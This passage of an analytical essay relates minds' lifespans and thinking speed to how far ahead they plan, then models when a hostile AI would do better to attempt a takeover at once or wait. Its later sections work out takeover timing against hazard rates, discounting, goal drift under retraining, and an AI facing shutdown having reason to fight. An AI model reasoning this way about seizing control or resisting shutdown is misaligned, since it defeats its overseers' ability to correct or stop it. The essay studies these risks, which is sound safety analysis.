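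On a slightly different schedule, with p = 0.6, the creature also keeps waking forever, but its subjective time after today adds up to only five times the present age of the universe. Its infinite clock lifespan therefore contains a finite subjective one. Dyson looked for the opposite, an infinite subjective life in a finite clock time, in a collapsing universe, where life might speed up as everything grew hotter. He concluded that it could not speed up fast enough.

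### What an accelerating universe does to the result

Dyson assumed that the universe would go on cooling towards absolute zero. Astronomers found in the late 1990s that its expansion is accelerating, and the simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that never thins out. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, point out that such a universe has a faint background radiation at a constant temperature. Life can't stay colder than this without using energy for refrigeration. The energy needed for each moment, kQT, then has a minimum, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of moments, however long the creature sleeps between them. Dyson seems to have accepted that his scheme fails if the acceleration continues, a point for which *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites a text of his from 2004.

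Whether hibernation works may depend on what causes the acceleration. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, Freese and Kinney consider forms of *dark energy*, which is whatever drives the acceleration, other than a cosmological constant. They describe each form by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is −1 for a cosmological constant. If w is constant and even slightly above −1, the background temperature falls as 1/t, which is faster than Dyson's schedule requires, so hibernation works. If w changes over time, the answer depends on how it changes.

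Observations have not settled which case applies to our universe. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies to measure how the universe has expanded. According to *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (2026), its second set of data, combined with other measurements, favours dark energy that changes over time, with a significance of about 3 to 4 standard deviations. But several analyses have found that result fragile, and one comparison of models slightly favours a cosmological constant. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) reports that the strength of the evidence depends heavily on which supernova measurements researchers include. Even firm evidence of change would not be enough to show that Dyson's scheme could work, because the background temperature would have to keep falling for ever and these measurements cover only the past.

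Krauss and Starkman also argue that the scheme fails in any expanding universe. A hibernating creature needs an alarm clock, which uses energy. An alarm clock made of finitely many parts always has some chance of failing, so it will eventually fail while nobody is awake to repair it. They argue that computing slowly enough to give off almost no heat doesn't help either, because a mind with a finite memory must erase something to take in anything new, and erasing produces heat. Each erasure must leave the mind in a lower energy state, and a finite system has only finitely many states, so the mind can have only a finite number of different thoughts.

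Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, replied that each side was right about a different kind of life. Digital life stores information in separate states with fixed energy gaps between them, and it freezes once its thermal energy falls far below those gaps. Analog life need not freeze. His example was a cloud of dust grains, from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, that thinks using electric and magnetic forces. As the cloud cools it expands, and the number of states open to each grain grows as the three-halves power of the cloud's size. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* notes that analog alarm clocks would not necessarily break either. Freese and Kinney offer a separate defence, that a growing cosmic horizon keeps making lower energy states available, but they call it speculative and are unsure whether such a system would still count as finite.

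Emulations and language models run on digital computers, so on Dyson's own account they can't live for ever. But Krauss and Starkman put the limit beyond 10⁵⁰ years, and a mind that has to survive wars and bankruptcies is unlikely to last nearly that long.

Memory creates another problem, even if Dyson is right about everything else. He thought immortality hardly worthwhile if one must eventually erase all trace of one's origins. He suggested storing records in quantities such as the angle between two stars, which a civilisation could measure ever more precisely as the universe expands. This memory's capacity would grow without limit, but only as the logarithm of time. Freese and Kinney conclude that in an accelerating universe a finite system can hold only finitely many memories, so life may continue forever even though every individual is mortal. Their conclusion about individuals assumes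 that a creature which has replaced all its memories is no longer the same individual, which some people would dispute.

### What persists in a present-day AI

Emulations raise this question of identity within a single working day. *The Age of Em* describes temporary copies, called *spurs*, that start in the morning and end or retire by evening. The emulations see the end of a spur as a part of themselves they choose not to remember, rather than as a death. All copies of one original person form a *clan*, which may last as long as the era does. The same worker has therefore lived for eight hours if we count the copy, or for several centuries if we count the clan.

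For a language model, we might measure the lifespan of at least five different things. The shortest-lived is often the running instance, a program on a company's servers that ends whenever an operator restarts it. An instance may serve many conversations at once, and a single conversation may pass through several instances. A conversation consists of text, so a user can resume it after a year with nothing lost. If a newer model supplies the next reply, the conversation has outlived the model that began it.

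A model's *weights* are the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine how it responds. They are stored in a file, which anyone with access can copy exactly and which doesn't deteriorate if its owner maintains the copies. A company that retires a model usually stops offering it to some or all customers, but needn't delete the file. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT, its chat service, for October 2026, about six months later. It scheduled no removal from the API, the interface through which other firms' software uses its models.

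Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. This greatly lowers the risk of deletion, but if the company had a hypothetical 5% chance of closing each year, the guarantee would last twenty clock years on average. A retired model whose weights are kept but never run has s = 0, so its expected subjective life from then on is zero, even if the file lasts for centuries.

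A character can last longer than any one set of weights. Anthropic has given the name Claude to a series of models with different weights and tried to give them a recognisable personality. Whether the same character persists depends on how similar we require the models to be, as it does when a new actor takes over a part. If the company trains the next model to behave differently, the character may end even though the name continues.

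Goals can last longest of all, because a mind can pass them on to successors that share neither its weights nor its character. A system that cared only about keeping a river clean would lose nothing by its own standards if a better system with the same aim replaced it. But if the replacement didn't care about the river, the original system would lose everything it cared about, even if its weights were preserved. For such a system, the hazard rate that matters is the chance per year that nobody effective is pursuing its goal any more, which could be far higher or far lower than the chance of losing its weights.

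## How far ahead goals reach

A mind may have a short planning horizon for several reasons. Suppose someone offers an AI system 100 hours of computing time today or 200 hours in fifty years, and it takes the 100. It may care less about what happens later, which economists call *pure time preference*. It may expect to be gone in fifty years, or doubt that anyone will keep the promise. Or it may have no idea what an hour of computing will be worth by then, and so give the larger number little weight.

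An observer could tell these explanations apart by changing the offer. A guarantee that the system will survive and get its hours removes the worry about not being there, but makes no difference to a system that doesn't care about the future. A reliable forecast of what computing will be worth would change the choice only if poor foresight was the cause. If the system has both and still takes the 100 hours, the likely explanation is pure time preference, unless it can invest them to get more than 200. In *Against discount rates*, Yudkowsky (2008) objects only to pure time preference. He accepts that inflation, better investments elsewhere and possible catastrophes can all make a later gain worth less.

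Economists have a standard way to include the chance of dying, which goes back to Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. As Milevsky (2011), in *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality*, writes the model, a person plans their spending to maximise the expected value of

∫ e^(−ρt) u(c(t)) dt

counting only the time they are alive. Here c(t) is what they consume at time t, u is how much good it does them, and ρ is their rate of pure time preference. With a constant hazard rate λ, and so a survival chance of e^(−λt), this becomes

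∫ e^(−(ρ + λ)t) u(c(t)) dt

The hazard of death, λ, adds to the time preference, ρ. Someone with ρ = 1% and λ = 2% a year gives future consumption the same weight as someone with ρ = 3% who can't die. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* leaves ρ out, so people in its model discount the future only because they may not live to see it.

### Why poor foresight looks like impatience

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) explains why someone who can't imagine the future clearly won't overrate and underrate it equally often. The agent in the paper's model is perfectly patient. It wants to know the value u of an event t years away, so it imagines the event and arrives at an estimate x, which is u plus a random error. The error is as likely to be positive as negative. Its variance (how widely the errors spread) is σₑ²t, which grows with t because distant events are harder to imagine.

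The agent also knows roughly what events of this kind are worth. One of the paper's examples is a trip to Philadelphia, which is better in June than in January. Let μ be the average value of such trips and σᵤ² the variance between them. An agent that knows its estimate is unreliable should move it towards the average, and should move it further the less reliable it is. If the values and the errors both follow a bell curve, the rules of probability say exactly how far:

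best estimate = μ + D(t) × (x − μ)

D(t) = σᵤ² / (σᵤ² + σₑ²t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = σₑ²/σᵤ²

α is the error that each extra year adds, relative to the real variation between events. The random errors cancel out over many agents, which leaves an average estimate of μ + D(t) × (u − μ). If μ is zero, this is u/(1 + αt). An observer who knew the true value of an event t years away would see the agents treat it as worth only a fraction of that value, and would probably call them impatient.

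With α = 0.1 per year, the fraction is a half at ten years, a quarter at thirty and a tenth at ninety. The agents' apparent discount rate, α/(1 + αt), falls from 10% a year for immediate events to 1% a year for events ninety years away. This can make them change their minds. For example, they would choose a gain of 14 in sixty years over a gain of 10 in fifty, because 14/7 is more than 10/6. Fifty years later they would take the 10 at once, because the 14 is still ten years away and seems to be worth only 7. People with a real bias towards the present also change their minds like this, and those who know it may want to commit themselves in advance. The agents in the model don't want to, because they expect to know more when the time comes.

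Poor foresight stops resembling impatience when the average isn't zero. Gabaix and Laibson give an example with μ = 1 and α = 0.1, in which the agents' estimates of distant events move towards 1. An event with a true value of −1 seems worth 0 on average when it is ten years away and 0.5 when it is thirty years away. An impatient agent would treat this distant misfortune as a small one, but the patient agent with poor foresight treats it as a mild benefit and might even pay to bring it about.

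In this model, more intelligent agents and those with more time to think discount less, because they forecast better. A faster mind could therefore have a longer horizon, since it can put more thought into each decision in the same clock time. How much longer depends on what limits its forecasts. If a thousand times as much thinking cut the error to a thousandth, α would fall from 0.1 to 0.0001, and an event would keep half its weight at 10,000 years instead of ten. But if half the error came from things no amount of thinking can settle, such as next century's politics, the half-weight point would move only from ten years to twenty. A world full of fast minds might also be harder to predict. In the emulation economy Hanson describes, which doubles every month or so, ten years would bring far more change than any human forecaster has had to deal with.

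### A rate needs a unit

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed, for simplicity, that we discount all outcomes at a constant rate per unit time, as *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* explains. For a mind that doesn't think at human speed, the result depends on which clock the unit belongs to. At a rate r and a speed ratio of s, an outcome t clock years away has the weight

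e^(−rt) if r is per clock year

e^(−rst) if r is per subjective year

A rate of 1% per subjective year therefore equals s% per clock year. The table gives the clock time in which an outcome loses half its weight.

| Speed ratio | At 1% per clock year | At 1% per subjective year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 69 years | 69,000 years |
| 1 | 69 years | 69 years |
| 1,000 | 69 years | 25 days |
| 1,000,000 | 69 years | 36 minutes |

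Two writers could agree that a mind has a discount rate of 1% and disagree completely about whether it will plan for next month.

*Rationalists don't care about the future*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, shows how much discounting by subjective time can shorten the planning horizon of fast-thinking minds. It imagines a civilisation that spreads from the centre of the galaxy at the speed of light, so that the number of stars it has grows roughly as the square of the time. Its members discount future value by half for every ten subjective years. If they think a hundred times faster than we do, the first ten clock years contain all but about two parts in 10²⁷ of the total value. The post concludes that they need not consider expanding beyond their own planet.

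At ordinary human speed, the first ten years would contain about 3% of the value, not about 97% as the post claims, and nearly all the rest would come before the end of the first century. At a hundred times human speed, everything happens a hundred times sooner, so about 97% of the value comes within the first clock year. If the civilisation discounted by clock time, thinking faster would not change its horizon. Exponential discounting makes the far side of the galaxy unimportant in either case, but the civilisation neglects the next decade because it thinks fast and discounts by subjective time.

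In reinforcement learning, designers usually set the discount per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step's reward counts for 99% as much as the one before. The weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so people often say the agent has a horizon of 100 steps. This is a convention, and rewards beyond the horizon still count. A reward 100 steps away has 37% of its full weight, and it takes 458 steps to include 99% of the total weight. A horizon of 100 steps is less than two minutes if each step lasts a second, but more than three months if each lasts a day.

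A designer who changes the length of a step without changing the discount factor also changes how far ahead the agent looks. A horizon of 100 days with one-second steps requires a factor of about 0.9999999. Faster hardware can shorten the horizon by accident. If it lets a trading program make ten decisions in the time it used to take for one, a factor of 0.99 per decision covers a tenth of the clock time it did before. A chess program on the same hardware still looks the same number of moves ahead, because its steps are moves in a game.

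### Whose clock?

Commenters on *Cryonics questions*, a LessWrong post about freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, raised the question of whether to discount future life by clock time or subjective time. One thought it better to save a few people for billions of years than thousands for dozens of years. Another replied that at a reasonable discount rate, such as 1% a year, saving the thousands would probably be better. The response was "By sidereal or subjective time?", with the remark that running minds on faster hardware could avoid most of the loss if the rate applied to sidereal (clock) time.

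Whether we discount by subjective time or clock time can change which option looks better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we can either give fifty years of ordinary life to each of 1,000 people or let five people live indefinitely at s = 1,000,000. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the ordinary lives are worth about 39,000 years in total. If we discount by subjective time, an endless life is worth 1/0.01 = 100 years, however fast the person thinks, so the five are worth 500. If we discount by clock time, each of the five experiences a million years per clock year, so each life is worth 100 million years and the five are worth 500 million.

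The commenter who had proposed the 1% discount rate decided that it should apply to subjective time. They argued that no time passes for a person frozen for a thousand years, so there is nothing to discount. Someone else replied that people probably do discount by clock time, which would explain why so few take an interest in the self who might wake up.

*Cryonics questions* describes a similar case. You captain a spaceship close to the speed of light and return after a year by your own clock to find that a hundred years have passed on Earth. The difference comes from relativity, not your speed of thought, but you still have two clocks to choose between. You have a year to wait for a good meal back home, but if you hope to see your daughter grow up, you will return decades too late.

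For goals about a mind's own experience, like the meal, subjective time is the natural unit if the mind dislikes the waiting itself. A traveller who sleeps through a long flight has less to complain of than one who stays awake. One argument for discounting the future also favours subjective time. According to Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, the best justification for discounting is roughly that there will be less of you around in the more distant future. If thinking and living are what make a future self less like you, the change should follow subjective time, and a frozen person should not change at all. In the standard version of this argument, you have reason to care about a future self because of both direct links of memory and character and indirect links through the selves in between. Ahmed argues that this version can justify only a form of discounting that others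 could exploit. Subjective time may be the right unit for discounting based on how much of you remains, but we still lack a good argument that anyone ought to discount this way.

Goals about the state of the world are different. A system that wants a river to be clean in 2080 has no reason to care less about 2080 because its owner has bought faster processors. If it discounted by subjective time, an engineer who raised s from 1 to 1,000 would unintentionally make it stop caring about the river's condition beyond the next few months. A commenter under *Cryonics questions* recommended running slowly or being frozen to bring future rewards closer. That is sensible for someone who dislikes waiting, but absurd for the river goal, because a system that discounted this way would score better while the river stayed just as dirty.

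Clock time is the better unit for the river. A system that cares only about the river may have no reason for pure time preference, but it would still have reason to allow for risks, and most risks to rivers depend on clock time. If its goal concerns other minds, their subjective time matters too. Whatever its own speed, an AI that looks after a city of emulations running at s = 1,000 could reasonably treat an hour's power cut as six lost weeks if the emulations keep thinking throughout but can't do anything they want to do.

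When a system's goal is to finish a task, both clock time and subjective time may be irrelevant. *The subject in subjective time* observes that duration is essential to many theories of well-being, but less obviously relevant to those based on achievements. Similarly, a system whose goal is to prove a theorem may have no reason to prefer proving it this year over next year. If its designers want it to hurry, they can set a deadline, usually in clock time because that is what their customers go by. They can also penalize each step it takes, in which case a 500-step proof incurs the same penalty at any speed. Either way, the goal gives the system no reason to care what happens after the proof is done, unless someone has worded the goal so that it never ends, for example by asking the system to make sure that no one ever finds a mistake.

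### Does a long life bring a long view?

*Subjective relativity, time dilation and divergence*, another LessWrong post, argues that fast minds would turn inwards instead of exploring space. To a mind a million times faster than ours, light would seem to travel at about 300 metres per second, and a journey to another star would feel unimaginably long. One commenter agreed that such minds would be impatient but wrote that "living a million times longer seems likely to counterbalance that".

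Whether faster thinking shortens a mind's planning horizon depends on why the mind discounts the future. If it has a pure time preference of 1% per subjective year and runs at a million times human speed, outcomes lose half their weight every 36 minutes of clock time, however long the mind will live. If it discounts only because it may not survive, its speed is irrelevant, and a mind with a good chance of lasting ten thousand clock years can plan a voyage that takes a century. Another commenter preferred something like this second assumption, and linked a machine's discount rate to its expected lifetime and to how far ahead it can predict. The post's author replied that the argument didn't depend on linking the rate to subjective time. It depended more on the returns lost by tying up resources in a slow voyage when they could be invested in making faster computers at home.

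A long life removes one reason to discount the future, and Yaari's sum shows how much difference that makes. Suppose two minds each face a 1% annual risk of death and care only about outcomes they will live to see. One has a pure time preference of 3% a year and the other 0.01%. Future outcomes lose half their weight in 17 years for the first mind and 69 for the second. If neither mind could die, the figures would be 23 years and about 6,900. The second mind's horizon grows far more because the risk of death accounted for almost all of its discounting.

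Selection may also favor minds that take a long view, because those that save and expand may come to control most of the resources, even if they start as a small minority. A comment on *Subjective relativity, time dilation and divergence* argues that someone is almost certain to leave Earth and that those who leave will shape most of what follows, so the majority's preferences hardly matter. Money could work in the same way. If two funds start out equal and each earns 3% a year, but one reinvests all its earnings and the other spends a third of them, the first will be about 130 times as large after 500 years.

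Selection is a good reason to expect long-term behaviour from the minds that remain after a long period of open competition. It is a weaker reason to expect it from any particular AI system, because people choose which systems to copy and many customers want quick results. Selection also acts on behaviour, and only indirectly on concern for the future. A fund that reinvests everything may belong to someone who cares deeply about the year 2500, or it may be run by a clerk following a rule that nobody has reviewed since the founder died.

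The argument from long life also fails in reverse, because a short life need not limit how far ahead someone's goals reach, as the woman planting oaks shows. Yaari's hazard λ applies to what people consume themselves, so it doesn't enter her calculation. A mind built to last a week could care about the next millennium and spend its week writing instructions for others. Making a mind indestructible, meanwhile, can't make it care about anything new.

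If long-lived minds turn out to plan further ahead, planning ahead may be the cause of their long lives. A mind with plans for the next century has a reason to protect itself or arrange for a successor, which a mind without such plans may not bother to do. The correlation would then not show that making a mind last longer would make it more far-sighted.

### What choices can reveal

Interest rates may not show how much people prefer the present for its own sake. A comment on *Rationalists don’t care about the future* describes agents who want only something they will buy in the distant future. They would still insist on the market rate of return before lending money, because a dollar that earns nothing buys less of what they want. Their everyday trades would therefore look like those of someone who preferred the present for its own sake. This challenges a comment on *Against discount rates*,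 which argues that if people will give up $1.05 next year for $1 today, then a gain today really is worth 5% more to them.

Gabaix and Laibson describe an experiment in which Blanchard and Hayden had monkeys choose between sooner and later rewards in an abstract task on a computer screen. The monkeys behaved as if they discounted at 10% per second, a rate at which a reward one minute away is worth almost nothing. When the experimenters presented the same delays as a foraging task, the same monkeys hardly discounted at all. Their lifespan and speed of thought were the same in both tasks, so the difference probably came from how well they understood each one.

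Gabaix and Laibson also cite a study of older American workers by Liebman and Luttmer. An educational programme taught the workers about the benefits of claiming their state pension later, and a year on, early retirement was four percentage points lower. The result fits the idea that some apparent impatience is poor foresight. It also fits a simpler explanation, that some workers hadn't known the rules.

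Other research on people concerns how long a delay feels. When people judge the length of future delays, ten years tends to feel much less than ten times as long as one, and their choices come closer to a constant discount rate when psychologists measure the delay as it feels to them. The mathematics is simple. If a delay of t years feels like ln(1 + βt)/β years, and a person discounts this felt delay at a constant rate β, the result is

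e^(−ln(1 + βt)) = 1/(1 + βt)

Gabaix and Laibson get the same curve from a patient agent with noisy foresight. An agent that is unsure how dangerous its world is can produce it too. If it thinks its hazard rate could be anything from zero upwards, with higher rates exponentially less likely and an average of α, its chance of surviving t years is 1/(1 + αt). Even a perfect record of someone's choices between sooner and later rewards may therefore not show which of these explanations is right. The human studies are evidence about how delay feels, but s stays close to 1 in all of them, so they don't show what would happen if a person thought a thousand times faster.

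Researchers can ask a language model the same questions, such as whether it would prefer $100 now or $120 in a year, but its answers would be hard to interpret. The model has learned from human writing in which people want compensation for waiting, so it may answer as a typical person would without having that preference. It will not receive the money, and the conversation will probably end long before the year is up. Even if its answers consistently implied a discount rate of 20% a year, we wouldn't know whether that rate came from a preference, a guess about the risk of not being paid, or an economics textbook.

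Better evidence would come from choices that affect something the model is already trying to do. Researchers could give it a long programming job with a fixed number of steps and let it use some early steps to build a tool that saves steps later. If it asks for a 20% return in the interview but accepts a 2% return on the job, its interview answers are a poor guide to how it acts. Researchers could also test which clock it uses by telling it in one version that it will be switched off for a month before a reward arrives, and in another that it will work during that month. A mind that discounted by subjective time would treat the month switched off as no delay, while one that discounted by clock time would treat both months alike. Researchers would still need to interpret the results carefully, because a model might dislike being switched off for another reason, such as the chance that nobody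 would switch it on again.

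## Does an undying AI have reason to wait?

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, writes about a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people whose aims conflict with ours. He thinks that writers on AI risk have concentrated too much on sudden takeovers. Such an AI could instead spend decades gathering resources and earning trust, until people depended on it so heavily that they could hardly resist. Yampolskiy gives three reasons why it might be willing to wait that long, each about a different quantity:

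1. The AI is functionally immortal (lifespan).
2. It experiences time differently from us (speed of thought, or how time feels).
3. It has long-term goals (planning horizon).

He concludes that even decades "might seem inconsequential" to it.

### Which premise matters?

Experiencing time differently could make it seem either longer or shorter to an AI. If thinking fast affects the AI's patience at all, it probably reduces it, since a decade at s = 1,000 contains 10,000 subjective years. At s = 0.001, a decade would seem short because it contains less than four subjective days, but a mind that slow would have little chance of outwitting anyone.

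Speed can also shorten the preparations. If the AI needs ten years of thinking before it acts, it can finish in under four clock days at s = 1,000. But if it needs a decade for people to build power stations or get used to trusting it, that will still take ten clock years however fast it thinks.

An immortal AI needn't act in 2030 for fear of dying before 2060, but immortality doesn't give it anything to gain by waiting. Companies don't die of old age either, and many plan no further ahead than next year's results.

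Long-term goals can give an AI reason to wait even without the other two premises. An AI with only five years left could leave the decisive step to a successor it trusted, as the woman planting oaks leaves her forest to others. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the AI's goals, though something that shares them must still exist when the opportunity comes.

Yampolskiy also points out that biologists and economists often see deferred gratification as a sign of intelligence. This may be true of people, partly because those who forecast well have less reason to distrust a distant reward. But if an AI only wants to win a chess tournament that ends on Friday, more intelligence will make it better at chess without making it care what happens after the tournament.

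We therefore need a reason to expect long-term goals. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) includes an "adequate temporal horizon" among the conditions that would make it rational for an AI to try to take over the world. The horizon must be long enough for the takeover to succeed and for the AI then to use its power. An AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes longer. Carlsmith calls this condition a weak point in the classic arguments for AI risk. Developers will want AIs that can, for example, make money over the next year, so those AIs will probably care about what happens at least a year ahead. But this doesn't show that they will care about the whole future, which the classic arguments often assume.

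An AI's planning horizon could still grow longer than the tasks it is trained on. A sensible owner who asks for the most profit within a year would want to hear about a plan that earns twice as much in thirteen months, and might train the AI to look for such plans. *Scheming AIs* also considers the possibility that training actively favours goals which lead an AI to play along now to gain power later. If it does, those goals will extend as far ahead as the strategy requires, though they needn't give all future times equal weight.

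### A stronger version of the argument

Yampolskiy's argument becomes stronger if we leave out speed and replace immortality with something more modest:

1. The AI wants something that would be worth nearly as much to it if it succeeded decades from now.
2. Its chance of success rises while it waits.
3. Something that shares its goal will probably still be able to act when the chance is good.
4. No peaceful course of action would serve the goal better.

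If all four are true, and the rising chance of success outweighs what the AI loses by delay, it has a good reason to wait. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses similar reasoning about an AI that wants to control its own rewards. People might shut it down if they found out, so it would have to wait until it had a workable plan for taking over. Acting too soon would probably fail, but once the plan was ready, possibly as early as next week, the AI would have no more reason to wait.

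The second premise seems plausible if people grow more dependent on AI every year. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI schemes to take it, because companies, states and individuals all have their own reasons to rely on AI more. Growing dependence would improve a hostile AI's chances, but it wouldn't be evidence that one was waiting. The AI's chances could also fall over time, since people may improve their defences and other developers may build stronger AIs with different goals. If its chance of success will fall from 20% now to 15% in ten years, the AI shouldn't wait even if it is immortal.

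Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out what happens without the second premise. The AI in his model earns a reward r at each step, and people permanently shut it down with probability p at each step. It can take over at any step. This always succeeds and ends the risk of shutdown, but has a one-time cost C. If γ is the AI's discount factor per step, its options are worth:

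never taking over: r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

taking over at once: γr/(1 − γ) − C

With γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, never taking over is worth about 50r and taking over at once is worth 99r − C. The AI therefore does better by taking over at once if the loss from doing so, C, is less than about 49 steps' reward. With γ = 0.9 and p = 10%, that threshold falls to less than four steps' reward.

In this model, if a takeover is worthwhile, the AI should attempt it immediately, because it would be no more likely to succeed later and people might shut the AI down first. Caring more about the future makes the AI willing to sacrifice more for a takeover now. A long planning horizon is therefore a reason to wait only if waiting improves the odds of success or reduces the sacrifice required, possibilities that Saklakov sets aside as more complex.

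He doesn't say how long a step is. If a step lasts a day, an agent he calls very far-sighted (γ = 0.99) gives a reward a year away only about a fortieth of the weight of a reward today.

Saklakov also claims that almost any misaligned AI would want to avoid shutdown, and supports this with a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to such theorems and discusses Turner's as an example. The comparison between acting now and later takes the AI's reward as given, so it doesn't depend on the theorem.

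### Twenty per cent now or eighty per cent later

Suppose that an AI can make one attempt to take over. It has a 20% chance of success now and will have an 80% chance in ten years. Failure costs it nothing. These numbers, like the rates below, are invented. Let h be the hazard rate per clock year that the AI loses its chance before acting, and ρ its discount rate per clock year. Waiting is better if

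0.8 × e^(−10(h + ρ)) > 0.2

which simplifies to

h + ρ < (ln 4)/10 ≈ 0.139

In the table, the value of waiting is the chance of success in ten years, reduced for hazard and discounting. The AI should wait only if this is higher than its 20% chance of success now, which requires its hazard and discount rates to add up to less than about 14% per clock year. How much it wants to succeed makes no difference, because the value of success multiplies both figures.

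| Situation | h + ρ per clock year | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hazard and no discounting | 0 | 80% | Wait |
| Successors usually inherit the goal, leaving a 2% hazard | 2% | 65% | Wait |
| Break-even point | 13.9% | 20% | Either |
| An AI with a different goal replaces it about once a year | 100% | 0.004% | Act now |
| 2% hazard, plus a discount rate of 1% per subjective year at s = 1,000 | 1,002% | Almost nothing | Act now |

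The last AI has the same 2% hazard as the one that should wait. A discount rate of 1% per subjective year would make little difference at human speed, but with this hazard it rules out the wait once the AI thinks more than about twelve times as fast as a person. At s = 1,000, the AI would wait at most about seven weeks for its chance to rise from 20% to 80%.

A sharp planning horizon gives a different test. Suppose the AI cares equally about every year until some date N years from now, and not at all about what happens afterwards. Success now would give it N good years, and success in ten years would give it N − 10. With no hazard, it should wait only if

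0.8 × (N − 10) > 0.2 × N

so N must be more than about 13.3 years. An AI that looks twelve years ahead cares about the year in which it would have its 80% chance, but it should still act now, because it would have only two years in which to enjoy success.

The AI could also act partway through the ten years. If its chance of success rises steadily by six percentage points a year and h + ρ is 14%, its best time to act is after a little less than four years, when the chance is about 43%. After allowing for hazard and discounting, acting then is worth about 25%, which is more than acting now or waiting the full ten years. In general, the AI should wait while the proportional growth rate of its chance of success exceeds h + ρ. Here that rate falls from 30% a year at the start to 7.5% by the tenth year, so the AI should act at once if h + ρ is above 30% and wait the full ten years if it is below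 7.5%.

The AI has reason to wait several decades, as Yampolskiy imagines, only if its chance of success keeps improving. Suppose its chance of failure starts at 80% and halves every ten years. If h + ρ is 2%, the best time to act is after about 18 years, and if it is 0.1%, after about 58. If both rates are exactly zero, so that the AI is perfectly safe and perfectly patient, there is no best time, because it would always do slightly better by waiting longer.

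### What if the AI is replaced first?

An AI still in training may face a high hazard, because more training could change its goal even if nobody intended it to. People might hardly care if one strange and useless goal replaced another, but by the standards of the old goal it would be a disaster. The developers might also correct the goal deliberately, or abandon the project because a competitor had a better model or a new chief executive had other plans. An AI that expects any of this has a reason to act early, even with poor odds. The first takeover attempt might therefore come from a weaker AI than people expect, and be easier to defeat.

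The strength of this reason depends on how quickly training changes the AI's goals. If an AI does whatever earns a high score in training, regardless of its long-term goal, training doesn't push that goal in any particular direction. But nothing keeps the goal fixed either, so it may change as a side effect of other improvements. If the AI could accept a small change, it would have to weigh how fast its goal was changing against how fast its chances were improving, as in the calculation above.

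An undying AI's decision about whether to wait depends on the hazard it believes it faces, which might be far from the real one. An AI capable of taking over the world would probably understand the world well, but it might still be bad at predicting its own future goals, since few of its training tasks would require this. As a result, some AIs might act too early and others might wait too long.

An AI that knows a shutdown is coming has an especially strong reason to act. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) revises a scenario in which a company discovers that its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned and shuts it down. The new version assumes that Agent-4 would not "go down without a fight". The scenario is fictional, but a real AI could have the same incentive. An AI that will be gone tomorrow can take the 20% chance now but can't wait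 for the 80% one. Saklakov adds that people who expect an AI to turn against them have a reason to shut it down first, and that an AI that expects this has more reason to fight.

War, bankruptcy and similar hazards remain after training ends. They are probably smaller than the risk from further training, but they limit how long it is worth waiting to gain the last few percentage points in the chance of success.

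### The goal has to last

An AI whose developer will replace it within a year may still have reason to wait if the next model has the same goal. Preserving the AI's weights does not give it that reason if nobody runs them.

In the example, suppose the developer replaces the AI every year, and each successor has a probability q of sharing its predecessor's goal. Assume also that once the goal is lost, it doesn't return. After ten replacements, the goal has survived with probability q¹⁰, so waiting is better if

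0.8 × q¹⁰ > 0.2

which requires q to be more than about 87%. At 98%, waiting is worth about 65%, nearly the same as with the 2% hazard in the table. At 50%, it is worth less than a tenth of one per cent. If the developer replaced the AI every six months instead, q would have to be more than about 93%.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses AIs that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to take over. Whether such an AI can count on its successors depends partly on its goal. The paper says it is hard to know how likely successors are to have similar goals by default, but basically rules out similar goals for an AI with self-regarding preferences. An AI that wants clean rivers can leave them to a successor with the same aim. But if it wants computing time for itself, a successor that wants computing time for itself is a competitor, even though we might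 describe their goals in the same words.

An AI might try to pass its goal on to its successor, but if its developers tried to give it the goals they wanted and failed, it isn't obvious that the AI would do any better. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests that developers could make inheritance less likely by changing the training data and its order from one generation to the next. This would make waiting less attractive, which might lead an AI to cooperate or to act sooner. Another comment points out that an AI might believe that misaligned AIs come to have similar values once they think carefully. Such an AI could wait with some confidence even if that belief was wrong.

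The second and third premises of the stronger argument also conflict. An AI's chance of success is likely to rise mainly because its successors are more capable, but the training that makes them more capable may also change their goals. If the developers instead left the AI unchanged, its goal would stay the same, but by the tenth year it would be an old model, much less capable than newer ones, and its chance might be lower than 20%. To have good reason to wait, the AI must expect capability to improve while the goal stays much the same.

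Whoever inherits the goal must also carry out the plan. Carlsmith calls this "adequate execution coherence", and compares an AI without it to someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't. A plan to act in ten years works only if each successor gives it priority over whatever else it wants at the time. A successor that shares the goal could still make the plan fail by deciding to act early.

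### Neither now nor later

An AI that has reason to wait rather than act now may have a better reason never to try. Carlsmith compares the AI's best plan for taking over with its "best benign alternative", the best thing it could do without taking over. He lists five factors that affect the choice:

- how much the AI values the benign alternative
- how much it values the world it would control after a successful takeover
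- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way
- how likely it thinks a takeover is to succeed
- how bad it thinks a failed attempt would be

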